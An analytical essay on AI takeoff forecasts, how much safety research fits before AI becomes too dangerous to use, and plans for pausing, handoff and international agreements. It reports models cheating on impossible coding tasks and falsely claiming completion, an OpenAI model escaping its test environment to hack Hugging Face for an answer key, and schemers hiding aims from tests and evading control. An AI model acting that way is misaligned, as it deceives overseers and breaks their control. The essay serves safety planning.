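| Share of AI research tasks AI can do | Speed-up of research labor | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.6 times | January 2026 |
| 67% | 3 times | Mid-2027 |
| 90% | 10 times | Early 2029 |
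| 99% | 100 times | Late 2032 |

In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen count the window from the threefold speed-up. It would last a little under two years if AI became too dangerous to use at 90% automation, and more than five years if that happened at 99%.

The model stops before takeoff. It does not represent research taste separately, and Kwa warns that superhuman taste could make AI development far more efficient and takeoff faster than his model predicts. So his result is good support for near-full automation in the early 2030s, but weak evidence about how long AI will take to go from there to superintelligence. The support is also not fully independent, because he started from the AI Futures Model and took many of his inputs from other forecasts.

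### How well the forecasts match the window

| Forecast | Start | End | Length or probability | Method | Match with the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI can do all of them | Median about 3 years | Growth model of chips, software and spending | Starts late for AI research, probably ends late |
| Same | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Less than 1 year | Judgment from software trends | Probably after the window closes |
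| Revision of Davidson's model, 2025 | AI can do 20% of AI research | AI can do all of it | 1 to 5 years | Same model, newer data | Starts early |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | AI does all AI research | Three years of progress | 60% chance within 1 year | Simulation of the software loop | Starts late, with no fixed capability at the end |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AI better than the best human coders | Superintelligence | About 1 year in AI 2027 | Human research time divided by speed-up | Starts late, ends late |
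| Lifland, in Kokotajlo and colleagues, December 2025 | AC | ASI | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years | Three-stage model, then judgment | Starts late, ends late |
| Lifland, on AXRP, 2026 | AC | AI matches top experts at virtually everything | Median about 1.25 years | Same | Starts late, has the most plausible end |
| Kwa, for METR, February 2026 | None | AI can do 99% of AI research | Median date 2032 | Eight-parameter model | Gives a date, not a length |

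Most of these forecasts start the window too late because AI speeds up research before it can replace all the coders. The August update makes it possible to estimate how long before an AC this happens. Lifland and colleagues assume that the coding speed-up minus one grows exponentially. In Kokotajlo's median estimates, this quantity doubles every five months, and the speed-up is 20 when an AC arrives. A threefold speed-up would therefore come about 16 months before an AC, because growing from 2 to 19 takes 3.25 doublings.

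The window might therefore open more than a year before an AC arrives. But that calculation counts only coding, and other research labor will probably speed up later. Safety work may lag further. Under the roadmap's guess, safety work triples in speed once research labor is 6.2 times faster, and coding reaches that speed-up only about nine months before an AC. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is also uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest about three and a half months, though he suspects that the staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

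The end of the window is harder to place. Davidson thinks AI that could do all cognitive tasks could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it tried. AI that matched the top experts at virtually everything would be similarly capable, though still well below ASI. A developer with ordinary safeguards would probably have to stop at that level or earlier.

If the window opens nine to 16 months before an AC and closes when AI matches the top experts, it would last about two to two and a half years, using Lifland's median of 15 months from the AC to that point. This estimate is rough because medians don't add up exactly and the two parts come from different forecasters. Better safeguards could lengthen the window, and early AI skill at hacking could shorten it.

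### The case for a longer window

Even forecasters known for warning about a fast takeoff give a substantial probability to a long one. Lifland's 80th percentile implies about a 20% chance that AI takes a decade or more to go from an AC to superintelligence. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years to go from AI that can perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years. These forecasts are slower than his simulations, partly because he allowed for delays in training and deploying AI that the model leaves out.

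Economic models produce slow takeoffs when something that AI labor can't replace holds research back. In Kwa's model, with inputs at the middle of their ranges, research labor has an exponent of about 0.21, so 100 times as much labor raises research output only about 2.6 times (100^0.21). Most of the remaining growth comes from chips. If chips also become scarce, as Whitfill and colleagues expect based on OpenAI's spending projections, AI would take years longer to move from week-long to month-long tasks.

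Chips also explain why Lifland's forecasts have such long tails. He expects growth in computing power and the human workforce to slow considerably in the 2030s. If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress would then depend on inputs growing more slowly than they are now.

A different argument is that companies and governments will take years to adopt AI even after it becomes capable. This would make AI's effect on the economy more gradual, but the length of the window depends on AI's capabilities. Slow adoption could even shorten the period when AI can help with international coordination, because negotiators and inspectors would start to benefit from AI later, while AI would become dangerous just as soon.

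Surveys of researchers often give later dates but little information about how long the window will last. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI academics with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines able to do every occupation. Machines that beat people at every task should be able to do nearly every job, so the 69-year gap mostly reflects how the researchers responded to the wording of the questions, not how long they expect takeoff to last.

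Slow takeoffs have also received less study. Lifland told AXRP that he finds them harder to analyze and less pressing, because people could respond once they saw one happening. Those priorities are sensible, but they mean that the detailed scenarios mostly describe fast takeoffs. Readers could easily think the forecasters are more confident of a short window than their probabilities imply.

More data may not soon settle how long takeoff will last. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of their inputs are intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of an AC. In December 2025 he thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of the inputs, and he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff in the next year. The forecasts of a one-to-three-year takeoff are reasonable central guesses, but they come from a small group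 of people who use one another's models.

### Whether an early start means a short window

In both Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model, takeoff tends to be faster if it starts sooner. Davidson gives two reasons in his report for Open Philanthropy. If AGI takes little effective compute to train, the gap between useful AI and AGI can't be very large. Developers would also reach useful AI while their largest training run still used a small fraction of the world's chips, so they could close much of the gap just by using more chips.

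In the AI Futures Model, the inputs that make AI labor effective before coding is fully automated also make it effective afterward. The forecasters also assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding probably improves quickly at research taste. Among simulations in which AI surpasses the best human coders in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the AI 2027 model did, compared with 17% of all simulations.

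The overall probabilities combine early and late arrivals, so a company that expects an AC within the next year should expect a faster takeoff than those probabilities suggest. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75% of that pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027.

Kokotajlo doubts his own model on this point. He partly expects takeoff to be extremely fast if it starts late, because a vast amount of computing power will be available by then. The first methods to reach the milestones would probably also use that power inefficiently, leaving AI researchers a lot of room to improve them.

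The numbers in Kwa's model make this doubt more concrete. Under his assumptions, a developer would have about 30 times as much computing power in early 2034 as in early 2029. The AI Futures Project's rule is that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, so the later explosion would be roughly 11 times as fast, all else equal.

Everything else would probably not be equal, and takeoff speed would depend partly on why AI arrived late. If every improvement proved harder than expected, the later steps would probably be hard too, and takeoff would be slow despite the extra chips. If developers had lacked one crucial idea while they kept building data centers, finding it could set off a very fast takeoff. The models mostly represent the first case, in which difficulty changes smoothly, so their correlation is more convincing for AI that grows out of today's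 methods than for AI that depends on a new one.

The correlation also doesn't imply that postponing takeoff would make it slower. In the simulations, a late AC is evidence that AI research is hard. Deliberately postponing AC doesn't make the research harder, and an overhang may build up during the delay.

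## How much safety work fits into the window

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that building superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult research. People are too slow and too few to finish that much research during a fast takeoff. Whether AI labor can make up the difference depends on how many years of ordinary research it can do in the months available.

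### From months to years of work

Suppose a safety project would take a year without AI. AI systems take over a share f of the work and do it k times as fast, and people do the rest at the old pace. The project now takes (1 − f) + f/k years, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

With AI that works 30 times as fast as people, six months yield the following:

| Share of the work AI does (f) | Speed-up at k = 30 | Limit if AI's share took no time | Work done in six months |
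|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.5 years |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 | 3.8 years |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 9.5 years |

When AI does 70% of the work, doubling its speed from 30 to 60 times a person's raises the overall speed-up only from 3.1 to 3.2, because nearly all the remaining time goes to the work people still do. When AI does 98% of the work, the same doubling raises the overall speed-up from 19 to about 28. So early in the window, developers gain most by finding more tasks that AI can do, and only later by running it faster.

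The formula in Kwa's model, 1 ÷ (1 − f), gives the limits in the third column. For January 2026, METR assumed that AI could do between a quarter and half of AI research tasks, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. That range is an educated guess about AI research in general, and the share may be lower for safety research.

Both formulas also assume that researchers who no longer have to write code can do the remaining work equally well. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect*, gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. AI can suggest precise versions of a question, but he expects that until at least late 2027, people will have to judge whether those versions capture the original concern. If this judgment makes up a tenth of the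 work, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. The speed-up could be lower still if only a few senior researchers are good at making these judgments.

### Why most of the work comes at the end

A constant speed-up is unrealistic, since AI systems improve while the window is open. Suppose instead that the speed-up grows exponentially from 3 to 30 over a window of length T. The total amount of work is

T × (30 − 3) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 11.7 × T

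A 12-month window therefore yields about 11.7 years of work, which arrives very unevenly:

| Months | Speed-up at the end | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5.3 | 1.0 years |
| 4 to 6 | 9.5 | 1.8 years |
| 7 to 9 | 17 | 3.2 years |
| 10 to 12 | 30 | 5.7 years |

Half of the work comes in the last 3.1 months. The first month contributes a little over three months of work and the last month contributes 2.3 years, so a developer that had to stop a month early would lose about a fifth of the total. This result doesn't depend much on the speed-up rising exponentially. If it rose in a straight line from 3 to 30, half of the work would come in the last 3.9 months.

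A three-month window with the same rise in speed-up yields only 2.9 years of work. But if the developer could then stop improving its systems and use them at a speed-up of 30 for three more months, it would gain another 7.5 years. The total of 10.4 years is nearly as much as the 12-month window provides.

Most of the useful labor thus arrives just before the closing threshold, from the systems that are hardest to keep safe. A developer that wants this labor has to get close to the threshold without knowing exactly where it is. It may lose control of its systems if it stops too late, but stopping too early loses years of work.

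These figures also qualify the earlier finding that, when progress accelerates sharply, opening the window sooner gains far more time than closing it later. In that example, opening it one doubling sooner added almost three months, while safeguards that held for two more doublings kept it open about three days longer. At a speed-up of 3, the added months allow roughly nine months of work, and at a speed-up of 30, the added days allow roughly three. Opening the window sooner therefore gains about three times as much work, although it gains about thirty times as much time.

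### Experiments and chips

All of this assumes that the 30-fold speed-up is real, but some research takes a fixed amount of time however many AI systems work on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. The same is true of some changes meant to make a model safer. Chen and colleagues' agents found training methods that corrected known faults, but the researchers did not test whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Testing this would require doing that training.

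The delay matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If a round takes two weeks, a three-month window has room for six rounds, while a human team working for 2.9 years could complete about 75. AI systems could run many more experiments in each round, which might make some later rounds unnecessary, but the window would end before they could follow up on a surprising result from the sixth round.

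The report also describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, even in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That pace is a sustained threefold speed-up, the level at which the example above begins. The forecast covers AI progress as a whole, which also depends on chips, so research labor could speed up much more. Even so, it suggests that 11.7 years of work in 12 months is optimistic.

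Safety researchers also compete with capabilities researchers for AI labor and chips. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* presents the hopeful view in a dialogue. Bob worries that a fast takeoff will leave too little time to solve alignment. Alice answers that the AI labor behind the takeoff could speed up alignment work by a similar amount. If she is right, each step in capability comes with about as much safety work as before, even if the window is short.

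She may be too optimistic. One rough guess is that the speed-up in safety labor equals the speed-up in AI research labor raised to the power 0.6, so a 30-fold speed-up in AI research labor would speed up safety labor only 7.7-fold. The ratio of safety labor to capabilities labor would then be about a quarter of what it is without AI. But capabilities research may get less out of its extra labor. In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, 30 times as much labor makes AI progress only about 2.8 times as fast. Safety work could therefore still gain on capabilities, provided it doesn't run short of chips itself.

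The company largely decides whether its safety teams have enough chips to test their ideas. If it raised their share of its chips from 2% to 20%, they could immediately run ten times as many experiments, without any improvement in AI. If it kept the share at 2% while AI multiplied the number of ideas to test, most of those ideas would have to wait. The speed-up formula would then overstate the work done, because it counts untested ideas.

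### How much people can check

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) compares how much AI agents doing research could write with how much people could read. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, they write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the world's computing power kept growing at its recent rate, the ratio would reach a million within four years.

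A lower assumed speed, such as the 50 tokens a second in the earlier example of copies, would cut the ratio to several hundred. The comparison should also use the time it takes to check a finished result rather than to read every token, since the head of a laboratory doesn't follow every thought of the people who work there.

Suppose checking a piece of research takes people a tenth of the time that doing it themselves would have taken. If a safety team spent all its time checking, it could approve at most ten times as much work as it used to produce. The speed-up of usable research would stop at ten, even if AI labor kept improving. The table shows how limits of this kind affect the 12-month window:

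| Checking time, as a share of the time to do the work | Highest speed-up | Work done in 12 months | Time in which the last half arrives | Gain from three more months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 30 | 11.7 years | 3.1 months | 7.5 years |
| 5% | 20 | 10.9 years | 3.4 months | 5 years |
| 10% | 10 | 7.8 years | 4.7 months | 2.5 years |
| 20% | 5 | 4.8 years | 5.7 months | 1.3 years |

A limit of 20 removes little of the work over the whole window. A limit of five removes more than half of it and spreads the rest almost evenly over the year. It also cuts the work gained from three extra months at the end from 7.5 years to a little over one. The case for staying close to the closing threshold therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can check what the systems produce.

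Code that must pass a fixed test and proofs that a computer can verify need little checking. Judging whether a set of experiments shows that the next model is safe could take much more than a fifth of the original effort.

Reviewers have plenty of reason to be careful with current models. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. The testers could recognize these failures because they knew no honest solution existed. In safety research, reviewers often won't know what a correct answer looks like.

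AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that lets a model recognize that it is being tested. If agents design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it. The volume of results will also pressure reviewers to work faster, and they will miss more mistakes.

Reviewers also tend to check less over time. Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation in which people stopped double-checking a system after its first few results were good. Less checking raises the measured speed-up, but it may not increase the amount of reliable knowledge.

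*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work too difficult for experts to understand. It quotes a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should be able to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance." A person could satisfy the wording of this rule by approving work they don't understand, but their approval would provide none of the intended protection.

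AI could do much of the checking too. Lermen accepts that developers will need automated summaries, but at his ratio each summary would have to condense the material about 10,000-fold, and people would have to trust the system that wrote it. Building a trustworthy overseer is one of the problems the alignment research is supposed to solve. Developers could reduce this circularity by using older, weaker models as overseers, though those might miss errors a stronger system makes.

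Bowkis and colleagues propose having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have much less to read. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from those studies alone, and the first agent would score higher the more accurate the predictions were. But this score would reward faithfulness to the original research, so if the original studies all shared a mistaken assumption, the new ones would contain it too.

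The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* applies a similar argument to whole organizations. It disputes forecasts that most alignment work will get done in a critical period of six to 12 months. Those forecasts assume that smarter AI automatically makes alignment research more productive, but the paper argues that progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity. If the paper is right, the last row of the table shows the result. With a limit of five, the final months are no more productive than the middle ones, so no short critical period stands out.

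On either view, companies should train reviewers and set up checking procedures before the window opens, just as they should prepare their research tools. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* predicts that a period of three months to three years will largely determine how AI turns out, and warns that some things take a while to build even with powerful AI. Cutting the checking time from 20% to 10% of the original effort would let about three more years of work fit into the 12-month window.

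### Where the cost of safety peaks

More labor is enough only if the amount of safety work needed doesn't grow even faster. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the level of safety needed to avert the danger as a function of capability. He measures both by the work it takes to reach them, and the safety tax is the ratio of safety work to capability work. At a tax of 10%, a developer has to do a tenth as much work on safety as on capabilities.

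The shape of the safety tax function depends on the problem. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals once, and applying them takes very few resources. Computer security needs continuing work because each advance in computing gives attackers new openings. Cotton-Barratt thinks most problems combine the two. The tax typically rises to a peak while people are still looking for a solution and then falls to a lower long-run level. A developer that could easily sustain the long-run level of safety work might still be unable to do enough at the peak.

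He expects AI to be unusual because it will do much of the research on both safety and capabilities. The tax rises if AI automates capabilities research first and falls if it automates safety research first. Suppose a company wants to do one unit of safety work for every ten units of capabilities work. Without AI, it needs to put about 9% of its labor into safety. With the speed-ups from the earlier example, 30 for capabilities and 7.7 for safety, it needs about 28%, even though the safety problem is no harder.

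Cotton-Barratt places the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, partly because he thinks systems about as smart as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent base of power or a leading AI laboratory, and a company looking for hidden misbehavior would have a good chance of finding it.

At the other end, he expects strong superintelligence to take less effort to make safe, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the general theory by then and developers will have had a lot of practice. Developers may also be able to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision. People would understand the dangers better too, which would make it easier to agree on devoting resources to safety.

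Cotton-Barratt expects AI's abilities to be most uneven in the middle of the transition to strong superintelligence. Before superintelligence, people still do much of the work of automating each field, so no field gets very far ahead. A strong superintelligence could speed up almost any field its owners chose. Between these stages, AI might be superhuman at capabilities research, which has good measures of success, but still poor at safety research, which may require something like philosophical judgment. Cotton-Barratt notes that the unevenness could also favor safety, but the period would still be dangerous because nobody could count on that.

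He isn't very confident in this picture, and both ends of it can be disputed. Rogero's argument about expert-level systems applies to the lower end, since hundreds of thousands of them working at high speed could be far more dangerous than one system of the same intelligence. At the upper end, a commenter thought that even a superintelligence that tries to do what people want has only a 30 to 40% chance of being philosophically competent unless developers make a special effort. If the commenter is right, the tax might not fall much after the peak.

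If Cotton-Barratt is right about the peak, it probably comes after the window closes. A developer with ordinary safeguards would have to stop at around the level of top human experts, before mild superintelligence. Work done in the window would therefore have to protect against systems that nobody could study yet. Some of the 11.7 years of work would go into methods that fail at the next level, and developers wouldn't know in advance which ones.

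### What AI can speed up in a negotiation

AI labor can also help governments reach agreements, but a larger share of that work has to wait for people. The record of nuclear arms control gives a sense of how long it takes:

| Treaty | Start of talks | Signature | Entry into force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | Almost 3 years |
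| INF | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 years |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12.5 years |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 21 months |

None of these treaties went from the start of talks to entry into force within a 12-month window. Only New START would have fit comfortably into the two to two and a half years estimated above, and its negotiators could build on START I.

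Much of the delay came from political events rather than the amount of work. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, and negotiations resumed only in March 1985. START I entered into force more than three years after it was signed, largely because the Soviet Union had broken up and several new states had to join. More capable drafting software would not have shortened either delay.

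If AI had done half of the work of negotiating New START 30 times as fast, the 11 months of talks would have shrunk to a little under six, but ratification would still have taken ten months. The total would have fallen from 21 months to about 16, a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

AI could help most with technical problems that stand in the way of a deal. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to detect underground nuclear tests, so they banned only the other tests, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Better verification might have made a broader treaty possible.

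An agreement on AI would raise similar problems. Under the deal Kokotajlo proposed to 80,000 Hours, companies would publish what happens in the data centers that train leading models, while data centers that serve customers would stay private. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that nobody was training a model in a private data center. An AI inspector might examine the confidential records and report only whether the company had complied. AI labor could speed up the design of such a system and the search for ways to cheat it, but technicians would still have to install any new equipment.

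AI could also draft treaty text, compare proposals and work out how each side would fare under them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI forecasting could help people manage systems that make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to build. Better forecasts could give governments a reason to start talks sooner, but only if officials believe them. A government that distrusts its rival is unlikely to trust a forecast or an inspection tool that the rival's AI produced, so both sides would need time to test them.

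Leaders can move much faster when they want to. The final round of talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and produced a text in ten days. The treaty was in force less than three months after the round began. The talks could move that fast because the two sides had already spent almost five years finding out what they could agree on. Governments can also follow an agreement before it is legally binding. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 and largely kept to its limits for several years, although the United States never ratified it.

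An AI agreement could fit into a short window if governments had already settled most of its terms and could put it into effect without ratification. If they began talks only when the window opened, they would have little time to agree on how to use the most capable AI negotiators and verification tools, which would arrive in the window's last few months.

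## Lengthening the window by spending a lead

A developer can lengthen the window by holding its AI at a level that is still safe to use, but only until its nearest competitor catches up. The developer can spend its lead by stopping capabilities work altogether, or more gradually by moving researchers and chips to safety work.

### Why a leader should keep part of its lead

Greenblatt and Larsen advise a company to spend most of its lead before handing the remaining work over to AI systems, but to keep some of it. After the handoff, those systems still have to build safe successors, which takes longer than building successors without regard to safety. If the company paused until a careless competitor had nearly caught up, that competitor would finish first.

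How much to keep depends on takeoff speed after handoff. Let L be the lead, T the time a careless competitor needs to get from the handoff level to superintelligence, and s the extra share of time that care requires. The leader gets there first if its pause is shorter than

L − s × T

With a lead of six months, this gives:

| Careless competitor's time to superintelligence (T) | Extra time for care (s) | Lead to keep | Longest pause |
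|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 1 month | 5 months |
| 4 months | 50% | 2 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 25% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 6 months | None |

A slow takeoff lengthens the window before handoff, but it also requires the leader to stay ahead for longer afterward. In the last row, a company with a six-month lead can't pause at all and still stay ahead for long enough.

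The leader would need to keep less of its lead if its AI systems found a way to end the race. Greenblatt and Larsen mention several ways. If safe methods turned out to need few resources, the systems could give them to competitors, who would probably use them. The systems could also help bring about regulation that binds everyone, or stop competitors by sabotage.

A lead may also last longer than it appears to. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing down the United States would slow China too. If a competitor six months behind moves at half its usual pace when it has nothing new to copy, it needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In the extreme case, where a competitor advances mainly by stealing models and algorithms, Greenblatt and Larsen think the leader would lose almost nothing by slowing down early.

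### How much time each plan provides

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possible responses by how much political will they need. The last column of the table below converts the time into years of ordinary safety work, assuming a constant tenfold speed-up. Ten is the maximum speed-up when checking a result takes a tenth of the effort of producing it.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety | Work at a speed-up of ten |
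|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 100 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10 to 30 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 1.7 to 7.5 years |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | Very little |

The work column overstates how much safety work would get done, because a leader under Plan B or C has to keep part of its lead, and AI under Plan A would not provide a tenfold speed-up from the first day. The differences between the plans are still large. A company that did everything right under Plan C would get less safety work done than a government could arrange in the shortest version of Plan B.

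Under Plan D, the team has a limited share of the company's computing power. It tries to get some useful research out of the AI and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort and the priority is to create more political will. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. We can't attribute the whole difference to time, since a world capable of Plan A would probably also be more careful in other ways. After weighing the risks against how likely each plan is, Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

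It is unclear whether anyone has a lead as large as these plans need. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, offers a guess that American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead of China's in quality. In the scenario, America's larger stock of chips widens the gap by 2029. The critique's author doesn't know whether the gap will grow or narrow, because China is ahead in electricity, power plants and industrial robots, among other things.

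A lead of eight months would be enough for Plan C but four months short of the lower end of Plan B. The leading company can't count on all eight months, because its nearest competitor may be another American company. If the government slowed down every American company at once, it could spend the whole national lead. It would still have to lengthen the lead to reach Plan B, for instance by protecting models and algorithms from theft. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore apply their Plan C advice to a government that regulates its own companies as strictly as it can without losing to China, but is unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects.

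### What a company could do with up to a year

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap describes Plan C for a company with a lead of one to twelve months. They assume its leaders will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but lean toward pressing on and taking a large risk of AI takeover to win. They think a takeover by misaligned AI would arguably be the most likely outcome even if a company followed this rough draft, because a lead this short doesn't provide enough safety.

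The plan has four phases. In the first, the company prepares until the window opens, when AI triples its research labor. In the second, it keeps improving its AI while it builds safeguards and learns to get good safety work out of systems that might be scheming. In the third, it pauses at Min-H, the lowest general capability at which handoff could work if the systems were also aligned well enough. The fourth begins with handoff, after which the company's staff no longer need an overall strategy of their own.

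During the second and third phases, the company also uses AI to gain more time. AI systems could design better ways to verify an international agreement or demonstrate the dangers to skeptical officials. They could also develop weapons that extend a country's lead, though a misaligned system might take control of those weapons. If any of this worked, a company that began with a few months under Plan C might end up with years, as under Plan B or A.

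Before handoff, the company has to find out whether it can trust its systems. It starts by trying to rule out scheming, because a scheming system would behave well on any test it recognized. Researchers can't easily study a system that hides its aims, so they practice on models they have deliberately made misaligned and hope that what they learn carries over. The company then builds tests of how the systems would act after handoff. It trains the systems on some of these tests and holds others back to see whether the improvement is general. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that building the test setups will be a substantial part of the difficulty, perhaps most of it. A company that had them ready before the pause could spend much more of its lead using them.

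The two main reasons given for pausing at Min-H are that each month of lead produces more safety work there than at any earlier point, and that researchers can study systems closer to the ones they will have to trust. Pausing there assumes that control measures keep the risk fairly low up to that level.

They think going further would add little because human understanding would by then be the limiting factor. The company would have to hold smarter systems back until people had caught up with the systems' work.

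The roadmap includes conditions for pausing before Min-H. If control measures stop working before then, continuing carries a substantial risk of takeover, so the point where the company might lose control of smarter systems becomes a natural place to stop. Greenblatt and Larsen would still accept some of this risk to save time for the work at Min-H. A company with a large lead can pause twice, and one whose competitors depend on stolen secrets can slow down to their pace early.

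Other conditions favor going beyond Min-H before handing off. The company might have control measures that still work on smarter systems and a way to use those systems' extra ability. It might have reliable methods for preventing scheming at higher capability levels. It might have a goal other than handoff that requires more capable AI. Or it might have no choice, as when a safety team can't stop its own company from training the next model and has to work with the result.

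All of this requires the company to recognize when it has reached Min-H, which may be hard. If AI stays weak at conceptual research that people can't easily check, it may already be speeding up the rest of AI research enormously by the time it is good enough for handoff. The company would then be trying to stop at Min-H while moving very fast. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to pass the relevant thresholds too quickly, and to keep people nominally in charge after those people can no longer follow what is happening.

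A leader could also stop advancing capabilities and let others overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety, offer the results to whoever took the lead, and show governments that it meant its warnings. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would allow this, and the new leader might not use the results well.

Another alternative to handoff is whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer so that people could keep up with AI. The roadmap's guess, made with very low confidence, is that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and a huge budget. That is at least four times the longest Plan C pause in Greenblatt's table.

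### How AI 2040 would gain ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes in detail what the international version might look like. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan argues that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

The American president in the scenario offers China a deal to hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal bans intelligence explosions but lets ordinary AI research continue. China accepts partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

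Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the mechanics in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through customer records. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's inspectors can monitor the other. Companies still train and sell AI there, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Public AI systems are supposed to be bad at AI research, and monitoring makes it hard to use them for it unnoticed.

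The ceiling rises quickly in the early 2030s and stops mid-decade at AI that outperforms top human experts. Enormous numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside the guarded data centers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved by 2040.

The pause is so long because Kokotajlo doesn't think a few months would be enough, even with expert-level AI doing the research. The interviewer asked why companies couldn't fix each failure as it appeared, citing a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. Kokotajlo answered that a capable misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so the worst failures may not show up in time to fix. He also expects methods to change several times on the way to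 superintelligence, and thinks developers may have to stop and redo training runs more than once.

He isn't sure that people working alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. The difficulty is getting such researchers, and most of the preceding years are for that. If people also have to check the results, calendar time matters more than the number of AI researchers.

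### Why not take longer

Alexander gives several reasons against a 50-year pause, even though time is valuable. The main one is that the deal would probably fall apart first. The nuclear agreements START and New START together lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

The scenario gives Plan A roughly a 50% chance of dissolving or becoming seriously weaker by 2040. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the figure more precisely as about 48% within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have a 72% chance of lasting five years, a 52% chance of lasting ten, and a 20% chance of lasting 25. The annual risk might fall as both sides got used to inspections, or rise as more capable AI made cheating more tempting. A slower plan still has to offer enough extra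 safety to outweigh the added chance of collapse, after which companies would race with all the chips they had accumulated.

The second reason is cheating. The authors expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, so a government could hide the rest and use them to build powerful AI in secret. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to go through an intelligence explosion.

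We can check this roughly with the project's own rule that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. If a covert project has about a thirtieth of the computing power that a leading company had before the deal, as in the scenario, its explosion would take about 11 times as long. The world in the scenario is roughly a year from superintelligence when the deal takes effect in 2030, so the covert project would reach superintelligence around 2041.

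The paper puts the chance that a covert project reaches the top-expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10%. That chance depends on how much the project can learn from others. It could copy any algorithm that companies published under the deal, so most progress under the plan is meant to come from larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't imitate.

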